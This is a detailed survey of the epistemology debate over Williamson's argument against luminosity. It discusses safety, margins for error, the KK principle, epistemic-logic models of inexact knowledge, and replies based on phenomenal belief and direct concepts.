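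Even a successful counterexample might not be enough to defend luminosity. The threat to the water comes from a stranger's spite, not from how the drinker judges what is in the glass, whereas the woman's own way of judging how she feels in case 5 could easily have led her to the wrong answer at almost the same temperature. Someone could hold that the drinker's kind of luck is compatible with knowledge and the woman's is not.

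Brueckner and Fiocco, whom Larrauri Pertierra quotes, read Williamson as arguing that if the woman mistakenly believes in case 6 that she feels cold, her basis for that belief cannot support knowledge there, and so could not have supported it in case 5 either. On this reading the inference is doubtful, because the falsity of her belief in case 6 is enough to explain why she lacks knowledge there, even if nothing is wrong with her basis. Williamson also needs the premise that a basis is not good enough for knowledge if it so easily leads to error, which critics of safety dispute.

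Jonathan Vogel accepts a slightly weaker requirement. As Srinivasan explains, he asks only that the belief not be *false* in similar cases, whereas ordinary safety requires that it be true. The difference matters if, for part of the morning, it is neither true nor false that the woman feels cold. The last case in which she clearly feels cold would then be similar to cases in which her belief is neither true nor false, and Vogel would still allow her belief in that last case to be knowledge.

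Vogel supports this with the example of a baseball umpire who is right about every clear pitch, however close, but occasionally calls a "ball" (a pitch outside the strike zone) when the pitch is too close to call even on a replay. Vogel thinks the umpire knows in all the clear cases. Srinivasan disagrees, and sympathises with a pitcher who complains that the umpire was mistaken to call a ball when the pitch wasn't one. She also cites one of Vogel's own examples, which favours ordinary safety. An urn contains some chips that are perfectly red and some that are borderline red. Someone who believes in advance that the chip drawn will be red does not know this, even if the chip turns out to be perfectly red, and Vogel agrees.

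Vogel's version would protect luminosity only where the in-between stretch is wide enough to keep false beliefs out of nearby cases. If a condition has a sharp threshold, such as Srinivasan's 100 units of cold, there is no such stretch, and his version has the same consequences as ordinary safety.

Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, raises a different problem for Williamson's claim that margins for error govern all inexact knowledge, the kind people have when they can estimate a quantity but not determine it exactly. In an LSE interview, *Thinking precisely about vagueness* (2014), Mahtani gives the example of a reader guessing the number of words on a web page. Even a correct guess isn't knowledge, because she could have added or left out a word without the reader noticing. But Mahtani argues that Williamson's reasoning fails when the quantity is the same in all close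 cases. The number of words in an ancient stone inscription, for instance, could not easily be different today. If a visitor always guesses 400 in such situations, and 400 happens to be correct, the belief is true in every close case, although the visitor plainly doesn't know it.

This is a problem for Williamson's general explanation of ignorance, but it helps a defender of luminosity less. Unlike the inscription, which is fixed, how cold the woman feels changes all morning, and at any moment she could easily have felt very slightly warmer.

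### Which cases are close

All these versions of safety depend on which cases count as similar enough to be "close". According to 3:16 AM, Hawthorne examined several ways of explaining this and found problems with each. If a case is close whenever there is some physical chance of it, people know almost nothing about the future, since there is always a tiny chance that they will die of an aneurysm in the next five minutes. Knowledge of the past becomes too easy, because there is no longer any chance of the past being different. Measuring closeness by direct similarity also causes problems. A person who drops a bag down a rubbish chute seems to know that it will soon be in the basement, but physics allows cases that start out extremely similar and end with something bizarre happening to the bag.

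Williamson does not offer an independent measure of closeness. Hawthorne recalled that Williamson, replying to Alvin Goldman, accepted that one may have to decide whether a belief is knowledge before deciding whether it is safe. Stewart Cohen objects that this makes the argument against luminosity circular. To judge that case 6 is close enough to case 5, one may already have to judge that the woman cannot know in case 5 if she could be wrong in case 6. Since she could be wrong in case 6 if she does not feel cold there, this judgment is the margin claim itself.

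Srinivasan largely concedes the point. A determined defender of luminosity can always deny that neighbouring cases on the cold morning are similar. But she thinks the circularity is vicious only for someone already prepared to deny the similarity, and that denying it is strange when the woman's sensations barely differ. Safety is therefore not a neutral test that could convince someone who starts out certain that the woman knows in case 5, but that person still has to explain why a mistake in nearly identical circumstances should not count against her knowing.

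Johnson (2021), in *Disjunctive Luminosity*, accepts basis-relative safety but rejects the version that Williamson's argument requires. On the account he developed with Dorit Bar-On, a true belief that one feels cold is grounded in the feeling itself, not in inference or observation. A false belief that one feels cold cannot have that ground, because the feeling is absent, so its basis is arguably too different for it to make the true belief unsafe.

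Similar reasoning would count too many beliefs as safe if people applied it everywhere. Weatherson imagines someone who correctly identifies a leopard in a place where there are also mutant cheetahs that look just like leopards. One could say that the person knows it is a leopard, because a belief caused by a cheetah would have a different basis. Weatherson objects that excluding such cases leaves the safety requirement with no force. Johnson has to maintain that feelings can ground beliefs about themselves in a way that leopards cannot.

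Another explanation would replace similarity with *normality*. Hawthorne noted that closeness is symmetric, so if one case is close to another, the second is equally close to the first. Normality is not symmetric, and Jeremy Goodman and Bernhard Salow use it to model why an ordinary person can know that they are not a brain in a vat, while a brain in a vat cannot know that it isn't an ordinary person. On such a view, case 6* might be less normal than case 5, because in case 6* the woman's belief has outlasted her feeling. Case 6* might then not threaten her knowledge in case 5, however similar the two cases are. To restore the argument, Williamson's defenders would have to show that such small lapses are a normal part of how people judge their own feelings.

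## Models of knowledge with a fixed margin

Philosophers who disagree about which cases are close can still agree on what would follow if closeness depended only on distance. They work this out using epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, in a form that Jaakko Hintikka introduced in 1962. A model in this logic consists of a set of *worlds*, which here represent cases, and a relation of *accessibility* between them. World v is accessible from world w if, for all the subject knows in w, v is actual. The subject knows in w that p if and only if p holds in every world accessible from w.

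In a *fixed-margin model*, the worlds are points on a scale, and one world is accessible from another if they are at most h steps apart. The margin h is a whole number of at least 1 and is the same everywhere on the scale.

The subjects of such models, unlike real people, are perfect reasoners. They know whatever follows from what they know, because it also holds in every accessible world. In *Very Improbable Knowing*, Williamson (2013) considers this idealisation harmless here, since "bad logic cannot compensate for bad eyesight". If a perfect reasoner can't know something on given evidence, a worse reasoner can't either. The idealisation also removes the difference between knowing something and being in a position to know it.

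### Eleven levels of cold

The eleven-case version of the cold morning fits a model of this kind. The levels run from 10 at dawn, when the woman is freezing, down to 0 at noon, so case 0 is level 10 and case 5 is level 5. She feels cold at level 5 and above. With h = 1, the worlds accessible from a level are that level and its immediate neighbours.

At level 5, as before, she feels cold without knowing it, because level 4 is accessible and she doesn't feel cold there. At level 6 the accessible levels are 5, 6 and 7. She feels cold at all three, so she knows that she feels cold. But she doesn't know that she knows, because level 5 is accessible and she lacks the knowledge there. She has this second-order knowledge only at level 7 and above.

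Each further iteration requires a level one higher. If knowing is one iteration and knowing that one knows is two, then three iterations hold from level 8, four from level 9, and five only at level 10. Six hold at no level, because they would require five at both level 9 and level 10, and at level 9 she has only four. With a larger margin h, the iterations run out sooner, since each one raises the required level by h.

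Two principles about introspection therefore fail. The KK principle fails at level 6, where she knows that she feels cold without knowing that she knows. *Negative introspection*, the principle that whoever doesn't know something knows that they don't, fails at level 5. At that level she doesn't know that she feels cold, but for all she knows she is at level 6, where she would know it. Knowledge still entails truth, because every level is accessible from itself. And because accessibility is symmetric between neighbouring levels, whenever she feels cold she knows that she can't rule out feeling cold.

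Williamson shows that KK holds throughout a model exactly when accessibility is *transitive*, meaning that any world accessible in two steps is also accessible in one. Suppose that y is accessible from x and z is accessible from y, but z is not accessible from x. Let p be true in just the worlds accessible from x. The subject then knows p in x but not in y, because p is false in z, so in x they don't know that they know p. Conversely, if the subject knows p in x without knowing that they know it, there is a world y accessible from x where they don't know p. So p is false in some world z that is accessible from y but not from x.

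On the scale of cold, level 6 is accessible from level 7 and level 5 from level 6, but level 5 is not accessible from level 7. Accessibility is likewise not transitive in any fixed-margin model with more than h + 1 levels. The modeller builds the margin into the model, so this doesn't prove that KK is false. Williamson's case against KK rests on his reasons for thinking that knowledge has margins, and the model shows what follows if it does.

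### Which conditions are luminous in a model

A condition is luminous in a model exactly when no accessible step leads from a world where the condition obtains to one where it doesn't. If such a step exists, the subject in the first world can't rule out the second, so the condition obtains in the first without the subject knowing it. Otherwise, the condition obtains in every world accessible from a world where it obtains, so the subject knows it whenever it obtains.

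If a chain of accessible steps leads from every world to every other, the only luminous conditions are those that obtain in every world or in none. For any other condition, some chain leads from a world where it obtains to a world where it doesn't. At least one step in that chain leads out of the condition, so the condition isn't luminous.

This result requires only an unbroken chain. It doesn't depend on how large the margin is or whether it is the same everywhere. To keep a nontrivial luminous condition, one has to break the chain, either by removing worlds or by allowing some steps in only one direction. If levels 4 and 5 could never occur, for example, the woman could never step from feeling cold to not feeling cold, and feeling cold would be luminous with h = 1. Engineers leave roughly this kind of gap between the voltages used in digital hardware. Most philosophical alternatives to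 the fixed-margin model rely on one-way steps instead.

### Improbable knowing

At level 6 the woman knows that she feels cold but can't be sure that she knows it. Williamson argues that a person can know something even when it is almost certain, on their own evidence, that they don't know it.

His example is an unmarked round clock face with a single hand, which can point to any of many evenly spaced positions. Someone looks at it from a distance. The strongest thing they know about the hand's position is that it is within h positions of where it actually is, an interval containing 2h + 1 positions. If the hand were one position further on, this interval would shift by one position too. So they know that the hand is in a particular interval of this length only when the hand is at its center.

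Williamson gives every position the same prior probability and identifies a person's evidence with everything they know. The viewer's evidence leaves 2h + 1 equally probable positions, and they know the interval at only one of them. So the probability on their evidence that they know it is 1/(2h + 1). If neighbouring positions are one second of clock time apart and the margin is five minutes, h is 300 and the probability is 1/601. Finer spacing can bring the probability arbitrarily close to zero.

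The same calculation works in the eleven-level model, except at the ends of the scale. At level 7, the strongest thing the woman knows is that she is at level 6, 7 or 8, and the chance that she knows this is one in three. At level 10, she knows that she is at level 9 or 10, and the chance that she knows this is one in two, because there is no level 11. Williamson made his clock round so that it would have no ends.

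The result is much milder for the claim that she feels cold. At level 6, where she only just knows this, she knows it at two of the three accessible levels, so the chance that she knows it is two in three. More generally, suppose a condition holds from some level upwards and she knows that it holds. Away from the ends of the scale, the chance that she knows it is then at least (h + 1)/(2h + 1), which is always more than a half. The chance becomes extremely low for knowledge that is as precise as the subject's powers allow and has limits on both sides. It doesn't follow that people who know they feel cold should usually doubt that they know it.

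The result is hard to avoid within its range. Raising the standard for knowledge makes h larger and the probability lower. Separating evidence from knowledge only replaces h with whatever margin evidence has. Williamson also considers viewers who don't know how wide their own margin is. He argues that if, from their perspective, the margin is equally likely to be narrower or wider than it really is, the probability that they know the strongest thing they do know about the hand is still at most 50%.

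### Separating appearance from reality

In the models so far, the viewer is never wrong. Williamson therefore extended them by making each world a pair of the hand's real position and its apparent position. What the viewer knows then depends on how far apart the two positions are.

In *Iterated Knowledge Isn't Better Knowledge*, Salow gives a version that is easy to calculate with. Someone counts 350 people in a lecture room but knows that they often miscount slightly. Their margin is 5. If the count is exactly right, they know that there are between 345 and 355 people. If it is off by x, they know only that the number is within x + 5 of 350, because they could easily have been off by 5 even when the count was right, and so could easily have been off by x + 5 when it was off by x.

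KK still fails. Someone who counted correctly knows that the number is between 345 and 355, but for all they know it is exactly 355. In that case they would know only that it was between 340 and 360. So all they know that they know is that the number is between 340 and 360, and each further iteration of knowledge widens the range by 5 on each side.

Some steps now lead in only one direction. If there are 370 people in the room, the counter can't rule out that there are 350, but if there are 350, they can rule out 370. Williamson sees the same asymmetry between sceptical scenarios and ordinary life.

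The model also distinguishes belief from knowledge. The counter always believes that the number is within 5 of the count. With 353 people in the room, this belief is true and the counter is not to blame for holding it, but the counter knows only that the number is between 342 and 358. Philosophers call such beliefs Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, who in 1963 described justified true beliefs that are not knowledge. Williamson's *Gettier Cases in Epistemic Logic* (2013) uses models of this type, rather than intuitions about particular stories, to argue that such beliefs are possible. In *Motivating Williamson's Model Gettier Cases*, Nagel (2013) finds that these models make unstated assumptions about how appearance relates to reality. She defends the assumptions as plausible idealisations, partly because they fit psychological research on metacognition.

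The model idealises the subject as always knowing exactly how things appear, so no accessible step leads from one apparent value to another. By the test above, every condition that concerns appearances alone is luminous in this model. This could mislead someone interested in luminosity, because Williamson simply stipulated that the subject has this knowledge. He called the stipulation a "generously unrealistic concession" to older theories of knowledge, and said that he finds it at least as hard to introspect what time it seems to be as to read a real clock. The model is about knowledge of the outside world. To apply it to the cold morning, one would have to distinguish how cold the woman feels from how cold she seems to herself to feel, and a defender of luminosity may deny that there is any difference.

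### Knowing one's own limits

The plain fixed-margin model also has a flaw unrelated to error. Dutant and Rosenkranz (2019), in *Inexact knowledge 2.0*, describe a clock with 60 possible positions whose hand is at 20, and a viewer with a margin of 5. The viewer can't rule out that the hand is at 19, but they don't know that they can't, because for all they know the hand is at 25, and from there they would rule out 19. The same argument applies to every position except 20, so in this model the only position that viewers know they can't rule out is the one where the hand actually is.

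This is implausible. People looking at a distant clock can usually name several positions of the hand that they know they can't tell apart at that distance. Supposing that viewers are unsure of their margin doesn't help, because then they don't even know that they can't rule out 20.

Dutant and Rosenkranz propose margins that widen as the hand moves away from some best position, such as the position where it seems to be. If the best position is 20, a viewer can't rule out anything from 15 to 25 when the hand is at 20, or anything from 10 to 30 when it is at 25. Wherever the hand is between 15 and 25, the viewer can't rule out any position in that range, and so can know this. They conclude that fixed-margin models understate what people can know about their own knowledge, which casts doubt on using these models against KK.

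The doubt is fair for the plain scale, but the margins in this proposal widen as they do in Williamson's model of appearance and reality, and KK fails here too. When the hand is at 20, the viewer knows that it is between 15 and 25 but can't rule out that it is at 25, where they would know less.

### One relation or two

In the eleven-level model, a single accessibility relation determines both what the woman knows about her sensations and what she knows about her knowledge. Several defenders of KK reject this feature.

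Dokic and Égré (2009), in *Margin for error and the transparency of knowledge*, argue that Williamson runs together perceptual and non-perceptual knowledge. Someone who judges by eye that a tree is at least ten metres tall needs a margin for error, because eyesight is inexact. But they don't use their eyesight to find out that they know this. On Dokic and Égré's view, KK and the margin principle can both be true, provided each applies to the right sort of knowledge.

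Denis Bonnay and Paul Égré developed a formal version in *Inexact knowledge with introspection* (2009). They drop the rule that each repetition of "knows" requires a new set of accessible worlds. At level 6, the woman considers levels 5, 6 and 7 possible. In the standard model, whether she knows that she knows something depends partly on what she would know at level 5. In theirs, it depends only on the worlds accessible from level 6, where she actually is. So if she knows that she feels cold, she also knows that she knows it, even though accessibility is not transitive. Feeling cold is still not luminous, because at level 5 she feels cold and doesn't know it.

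In *Intransitivity and Vagueness* (2004), the computer scientist Joseph Halpern drops the assumption that the real value alone determines which worlds a subject can tell apart. In his model, two worlds are indistinguishable to a subject if and only if the subject's internal state is the same in both. Sameness is transitive, so KK holds. The model may suit someone estimating the height of a tree, but as a reply to Williamson about feelings it begs the question, because it assumes that people can always tell which internal state they are in.

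Nilanjan Das and Bernhard Salow's *Transparency and the KK Principle* (2018) starts from how people find out what they think. Someone who wonders whether they believe that the shop is open usually considers whether the shop is open, rather than examining their own mind. If people can learn what they *know* in the same way, the basis for knowing that the shop is open is also a basis for knowing that one knows it. Each iteration of knowledge then requires no extra margin. It is less clear how far this helps with the cold morning, because there the question about the world and the question about oneself are the same.

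### Normality instead of distance

Other defenders of KK replace distance with normality. In *Epistemology Normalized*, Goodman and Salow (2022) use the example of Bjorn, who steps on a cheap digital scale that reads 175.4 pounds. The closer his real weight is to the reading, the more normal the situation. Suppose one situation is *sufficiently* more normal than another if the scale's error is at least a pound smaller. Suppose also that Bjorn really weighs 173.9 pounds, so the scale is off by 1.5.

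One option is that Bjorn can rule out only situations sufficiently less normal than his own. These are situations where the error is at least 2.5 pounds, so he knows that he weighs more than 172.9 and less than 177.9 pounds. This option drops the symmetry of the fixed-margin model but keeps a margin, and KK fails.

The other option lets Bjorn rule out more. He can rule out every situation except those at least as normal as his own and those with an error of less than a pound, which are normal enough to remain open whatever happens. He then knows that he weighs at least 173.9 pounds, which is his exact weight. Williamson calls this "cliff-edge" knowledge, because what Bjorn knows would have been false if he had been any lighter. KK holds, because in every situation that Bjorn can't rule out he would know at least as much as he does now. Goodman and Salow (2021) present both options in *Knowledge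 from Probability* and remain neutral between them.

The second option breaks the chain of worlds, because accessible steps lead from large errors to small ones but not from an error of 1.5 pounds to a larger one. The condition that the scale is off by at most 1.5 pounds is therefore luminous for anyone who sees that reading. This is surprising, since philosophers have usually looked for luminous conditions in the mind.

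Other models divide up normality more coarsely. As Goodman and Salow explain, Daniel Greco treats situations as simply normal or abnormal. In normal situations, people know whatever follows from their evidence together with the fact that conditions are normal. In abnormal ones, they know only what their evidence entails. But a scale with a moderate error should leave Bjorn knowing less than an accurate one would and more than a wildly inaccurate one would, which two categories can't capture. Robert Stalnaker solves this problem by allowing several levels of normality. However, some differences in the size of the error still don't affect normality while others do, which Goodman and Salow find unnatural.

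Cohen and Comesaña (2013), in *Williamson on Gettier Cases in Epistemic Logic and the Knowledge Norm*, defend their own models, in which knowledge iterates. On their view, if the scale reads far above Bjorn's weight, he can still know that it doesn't read far below it. Their models drop the assumption that errors of the same size in opposite directions should be treated alike. Carter and Goldstein (2021), in *The Normality of Error*, question whether accuracy is always the most normal outcome. An author who has checked every sentence of a long book should still expect a mistake somewhere, so a book without errors may be less normal than one with a few. Their main subject is justified belief, but the point applies to any model that treats perfect accuracy as the norm.

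Two things count against using normality to defend KK. First, suppose the traveller who reads the stopped station clock has also noticed a queue forming at the coffee shop, where queues are slightly more common on the hour. Goodman and Salow point out that if cliff-edge knowledge is possible, the traveller may come to know the approximate time from the stopped clock. They regard this as an important but not decisive consideration in favour of margins. Second, the derivation of KK assumes that a person's evidence always entails what their evidence is. This is reasonable for a digital display, but it amounts to assuming that evidence is luminous.

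The normality approach can support either side of the debate over KK. The option on which KK fails is the simpler of the two, and it rules out cliff-edge knowledge without relying on safety. So counterexamples to safety don't by themselves refute margins for error.

### Knowledge that iterates without end

In a fixed-margin model where the worlds form an unbroken chain, nobody can know something nontrivial, know that they know it, and so on without end. If KK holds, everything people know iterates in this way. In 2024, Simon Goldstein defended the intermediate position that some of people's knowledge iterates endlessly, but not all of it.

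One of his proposals lets the margin shrink as the error grows. In Salow's version for the lecture room, the margin is 5 for miscounts below 5, then 4 for miscounts below 10, and so on down to 0 for miscounts of 25 or more. Starting from a correct count, no chain of accessible steps leads past a miscount of 25. The counter therefore has endless iterations of the knowledge that there are at most 375 people in the room, but knows that there are at most 355 without knowing that they know it. The drawback is that large miscounts have no margin. Fiat (2025), in *Knowing to infinity*, argues that this drawback is avoidable, and that a plausible margin principle is consistent with having endless iterations of some knowledge and not of the rest.

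Salow doubts that extra iterations have any value. Suppose the count of 350 was right, and a trustworthy oracle announces that the counter didn't miscount by 1 to 5. This rules out every number from 345 to 355 except 350, and so removes every chain of possibilities that led from 350 to larger errors. The counter now knows that there are exactly 350 people, and has as many iterations of this knowledge as of their knowledge about the oracle and the set-up. So they also have many iterations of the knowledge that there are at most 355 people, where before they had only one.

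But the announcement did not support that claim, because the oracle would have said the same thing if there had been 356 people or more. If the room's safety limit is 355, an officer who should have recounted before the announcement should still recount after it.

One might reply that the announcement destroys the counter's original knowledge, because ruling out small errors makes large ones more probable. By Salow's figures, the probability that the number is between 345 and 355 would fall from about 92% to about 61%. He therefore gives a second version, in which the oracle also says that the counter didn't overcount and extends the range of miscounts it rules out to 7. The probability then rises to 94%, and the example works as before.

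Salow takes this as some support for KK. Several philosophers who reject KK hold that it is careless to assert something, or to act on it when much is at stake, without knowing that one knows it. On that view, each further iteration should improve a person's position, but it doesn't in the lecture room. If KK is true, the problem doesn't arise, because anyone who knows something already has every iteration. A defender of margins can instead give up the rule about carelessness and say that the officer needs a safer count, however many iterations the first count allows.

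## States that contain the belief about themselves

Srinivasan's argument from dispositions depends on case 6*, in which the woman no longer feels cold but still believes that she does. This case is possible only if the belief can outlast the feeling, as a belief that it is raining can outlast the rain. Several critics of Williamson deny that it can. They hold that the two have a *constitutive connection*, meaning that either the feeling partly consists in the belief or the belief partly consists in the feeling.

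If such a connection exists, case 6* may be impossible, and Srinivasan accepts that her argument from dispositions then fails. Williamson designed another argument, about degrees of confidence, to work even if the connection exists.

### One state that is both feeling and belief

Weatherson imagines a Mr Davis who wakes up feeling cold, reads by the window while the sun comes round, and is almost hot by noon. Weatherson supposes that a single brain state is both Mr Davis's feeling of cold and his belief that he feels cold, so he cannot feel cold without believing that he does. This differs from the arrangement one might expect, in which one part of the brain produces the feeling and another keeps track of it.

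Suppose that, like the woman, he feels cold in case 5 but not in case 6. In case 5 he believes that he feels cold, which is false in case 6. This violates strong safety, which requires what he believes to be true in every similar case. But the belief itself is never false. In case 6 no part of his brain constitutes a feeling of cold, so the belief has either disappeared or turned into the true belief that he does not feel cold.

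Weatherson's test for knowledge is whether the belief itself could easily have been false, as a lucky guess at a sum could. Mr Davis's belief passes because he could not have had it without feeling cold, even though he could easily have stopped feeling cold.

Mr Davis also has ordinary judgements about his feelings, which Weatherson calls *judgemental* beliefs to distinguish them from the *phenomenal* beliefs that are themselves feelings. Judgemental beliefs come from a kind of inner perception. They can be wrong, and they can be complicated, like the belief that he feels cold if and only if it is Monday. In case 5 he may believe in both ways that he feels cold. Weatherson allows that Williamson's argument may show the judgemental belief isn't knowledge, since he could still have it in case 6. If Mr Davis judges in case 5 that he is *not* cold, this may even prevent his phenomenal belief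 from being knowledge, though Weatherson maintains that he would still be in a position to know.

This distinction limits what the reply can achieve. When the woman on the cold morning asks herself whether she still feels cold, her answer is presumably a judgement. She might have a phenomenal belief that counts as knowledge and still be unable to answer reliably.

A more basic objection is that a feeling can't be a belief because it lacks the sentence-like structure of beliefs. Weatherson replies that the best evidence for such structure is empirical, and that some of Mr Davis's beliefs could be simpler. Phillips (2024) raises a related difficulty in *Luminosity and the Phenomenal*. Philosophers such as Gareth Evans and Christopher Peacocke have argued that experience is more finely grained than the concepts people use in their beliefs.

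Weatherson's argument allows the feeling to be only part of the belief, as in "I feel thus", where "thus" picks out the feeling itself. But he concedes that the argument fails if the belief is "I feel F", where F is an attempt to describe the feeling.

Weatherson's claims here are modest. He chose feeling cold because it is "not laughable" that this state includes a belief about itself. He doesn't think the same of knowing where to buy the best Guinness, and he agrees with Williamson that someone can know this without knowing that they know it. He also considers it an open question whether anyone's mind works like Mr Davis's. He refuses to base the rest of human knowledge on such states because it is not an open question whether people know anything.

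### A weaker link

Berker proposes a weaker condition that requires no theory about brain states: if someone has done everything they can to decide whether they feel cold, and they believe that they do, then they do feel cold.

Berker's condition blocks the step from ordinary safety to the margin claim. To show that the woman's belief in case 5 is unsafe, Williamson's defenders need a false belief in a very similar case, either case 6 or the merely possible case 6*. The woman concentrates as hard as she can all morning, so Berker's condition implies that she has no false belief in case 6. It also rules out case 6*, provided she concentrates just as hard there. If her attention lapsed, she could still form a false belief, but she would form it in a different way.

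Berker's condition makes the woman infallible about feeling cold, but it does not by itself make feeling cold luminous. She could satisfy it and still stop believing that she feels cold after case 4, even though she still feels cold in case 5. Srinivasan considers a stronger version, on which someone who has done everything they can to decide believes that they feel cold if *and only if* they do. The woman then has a true belief in every case where she feels cold, but a defender of luminosity must still show that these beliefs are knowledge.

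Berker argues that assuming there is no such link would beg the question, since many philosophers believe in luminosity because they think there is one. Srinivasan replies that they often designed their accounts of the link to save luminosity. Such an account is evidence for luminosity only if there are other reasons to accept the account. She adds that the interesting question is whether human beings' beliefs and feelings are linked in this way, so describing a possible creature like that isn't enough.

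### Concepts that contain experiences

According to a view that Srinivasan associates with Sydney Shoemaker, Crispin Wright and others, it is a conceptual truth that people are always in a position to know what they are feeling. In an extreme version, feeling cold is just believing, perhaps after deliberation, that one feels cold, so there is no separate feeling that the belief could be wrong about. Phillips objects that babies and animals have feelings even though they lack the concepts to form beliefs about them.

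Other accounts start from the feeling. *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief* (Chalmers 2003) uses Frank Jackson's example of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has only seen in black and white. When she first sees something red, she can think of the new quality as the one that red things usually cause in people, or as "this quality, whatever it is". Chalmers argues that she also gains a concept of what the quality is like.

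He compares Mary with Jack, who is about to see Jill's favourite shape. Jack can think "Her favourite shape is *this* shape" while Jill shows it to him, but he learns something further when he thinks "This shape is a circle." Mary also learns something further when she recognises what "this quality" is like.

Chalmers calls a concept *direct* if the experience itself helps to determine its content. Mary attends to the redness she is experiencing and forms a direct concept of it. If she then applies the concept to that same experience, she has a *direct phenomenal belief*. The philosopher Katalin Balog compares direct concepts to quotation. The expression "'tree'", with its quotation marks, contains the word it refers to, and a direct concept similarly contains an experience.

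Chalmers doesn't claim to have refuted every alternative. He also assumes that what experiences are like can't be reduced to physical or functional concepts, which some philosophers reject.

Barz, in *Luminosity Guaranteed*, uses direct concepts to defend luminosity, partly because they don't commit him to materialism, as he thinks Weatherson's brain states do. In case 5, Mr Davis forms a concept from his sensation and believes he is having a sensation of that kind. In case 6, his sensation is slightly different. He can't tell the difference, but he can't keep his old belief, because it contained a sensation he no longer has. He can only form a new belief from the new sensation, and this belief is also true.

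Barz argues that such beliefs meet even a stricter safety condition, which also counts a true belief as unsafe if the person would have been almost as confident of a falsehood in a very similar case. Suppose believing something requires a confidence of at least 0.8, and Mr Davis's confidence in case 5 is exactly 0.8. His confidence in case 6 would probably be only slightly lower, perhaps 0.7999, although he no longer has the sensation.

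Barz has two answers. Mr Davis's belief in case 5 was about that particular moment, so it remains true afterwards. In case 6, the claim that he has the old sensation would be false, but he can't have any confidence in it, because he can no longer form the concept.

The point about time doesn't help the argument much. Someone who believes at noon that it is raining believes something about noon, which remains true after the rain stops, but nobody would conclude that rain is luminous. So the argument depends on the missing concept. Barz considers a way around this, in which Mr Davis could think in case 6 "I am now undergoing *that*", referring to the sensation he had a moment earlier. That thought would be false, and he would be almost as confident of it as he was of his earlier belief.

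Barz replies that the two thoughts are too different for one to threaten the other, just as "The morning star is shining" differs from "The evening star is shining", although both are about Venus. This is the least convincing step, because the safety requirement is meant to exclude beliefs that could easily have gone wrong, and Mr Davis, who notices no change in his sensation, would probably not notice that he had moved from one thought to the other.

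### "I feel thus" and "I feel cold"

Duncan also relies on direct concepts, but he accepts Williamson's claim that feeling cold and being in pain are not luminous. He defends the luminosity of conditions that people can express by saying "I feel thus" while attending to a sensation.

Let F be the direct concept that the woman forms from her exact sensation in case 5. A margin claim for F would imply that if she knows in case 5 that she feels F, she still feels F in case 6. Duncan concludes that this claim is false, because she does know in case 5 that she feels F, but her sensation has changed by case 6. She could not falsely believe in case 6 that she feels F, since she could no longer form the concept. Nor could she mistake F in case 5 for a slightly different sensation G, because she would need to have G to form a direct concept of it.

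Duncan accepts that in case 6 the subject may falsely believe that she feels cold, or that her sensation hasn't changed. To know that she feels *cold*, she has to classify her sensation as well as have it. In case 5 her sensation is only just a cold one, so she may know that she feels thus but be unable to know whether feeling thus is feeling cold. Williamson's conclusion about feeling cold therefore holds even if Duncan is right.

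It is also unclear how much someone knows when they know that they feel thus. In an example that goes back to Wittgenstein, a man puts his hand on top of his head and says "I am *this* tall." He is right, but he may have no idea of his height. Phillips points out that "I am here" is also always true, and nobody thinks this makes people's locations luminous. One could even say "She feels thus!" about someone else and be right, provided "thus" picked out her feeling.

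Barz admits that he has sometimes found this objection compelling, but answers that a blindfolded person can point at something and say "This is a tree" with no idea what they are pointing at, whereas nobody can form a direct concept without some idea of what the sensation is like. Duncan agrees, and thinks such knowledge can support further knowledge. If the woman's sensation is definitely cold, she can apply her ordinary concept of cold to it fairly reliably and conclude that she feels cold. This seems right for the early morning, when Williamson's argument also allows her to know that she feels cold, but in case 5 she could easily misapply the concept.

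Phillips doubts that direct concepts can support any useful inferences without losing their guarantee. Suppose the woman wants to infer from "I feel thus" that she doesn't feel hot. If her concept of hot is also direct, she can form it only while feeling hot, so she can't have both thoughts at once. If it is an ordinary concept, which she keeps when the feeling is absent, she can make the inference. But then, Phillips argues, another ordinary concept could support the same inferences as her direct concept of cold. She could apply that concept in case 6, after she had stopped feeling cold, without noticing that she had switched. He concludes that, for the purposes of knowledge, this would count as holding the same belief falsely a moment later.

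Gertler's *Renewed Acquaintance* (2012) responds to a related challenge, that having a concept of an experience consists in having certain dispositions. A defender of direct concepts can say that two concepts may support the same inferences and still differ, because only one of them contains the feeling. Phillips finds this ad hoc, since the woman could not notice the difference. His argument may not show that direct concepts are impossible, but it does show that their guarantee covers little, because she needs concepts that she could misapply to compare her sensation with any that she isn't having.

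Some philosophers would accept that this kind of self-knowledge can't be put into words. According to Shabasson's *Having Experience and Knowing Experience* (2024), some of them hold that people know their experiences through a direct relation to an object or property, rather than by knowing *that* something is the case. This might explain why nobody can convey what red looks like to someone who has never seen it. But luminosity requires, by definition, knowing *that* a condition obtains, so this other kind of knowledge would not make any condition luminous.

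### Beliefs with no separate basis

Johnson tries to defend knowledge of "I feel cold" itself, using his view that the feeling grounds the belief directly. If someone asks a woman in pain why she believes she is in pain, the natural answer is "Because I am." Similarly, someone who says "I want to go for a run" is expressing the desire, and that desire is the reason both for saying this and for believing it.

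Weatherson and Barz each rely on a kind of belief that can't be false, but Johnson doesn't. On his view, a nervous patient may believe they are in intense pain while the dentist's drill is still approaching. Likewise, the woman may still believe in case 6 that she feels cold, and she may be unable to tell this case from case 5. Johnson denies that this threatens her knowledge in case 5, because a belief grounded in the feeling itself doesn't require an ability to tell real feelings from imitations.

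This is more plausible for someone crying out in pain than for the woman on the cold morning, who examines her sensations for hours to decide whether she still feels cold. She seems to be using the sort of ability that Johnson says she doesn't need. If his argument works, it shows that her true beliefs are safe, but not that she has a true belief whenever she feels cold. He concludes that people can *ordinarily* know they are in a state when they can express it by saying so. Williamson could accept this, because his counterexamples are confined to boundary cases.

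### Whether such knowledge is an achievement

Srinivasan ends with a dilemma for anyone who defends luminosity by appealing to a constitutive connection. If knowing that one feels cold is a cognitive achievement, like other knowledge, it has to meet the usual demands, such as reliability, and she argues that people don't meet them in boundary cases. If the knowledge instead comes with the feeling because of how our concepts work, those demands may not apply and luminosity can survive, but its defenders have changed what they mean by knowledge. Srinivasan says that in one sense Williamson has no argument against these defenders, but in another they have already conceded his central point.

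The dilemma is hardest for the view that self-knowledge is a conceptual truth. Duncan's answer is that "I feel thus" expresses an achievement, since people have to attend carefully to form a direct concept, and someone could go through life without ever doing so. He doesn't ask for an exemption from reliability either, because a belief that can't be false is as reliable as a belief can be. However, the woman's effort goes into attending to her sensation, and once she has done that, she can't get the answer wrong. She could still be wrong about whether the sensation is cold, and Duncan accepts that she may not be in a position to know whether it is.

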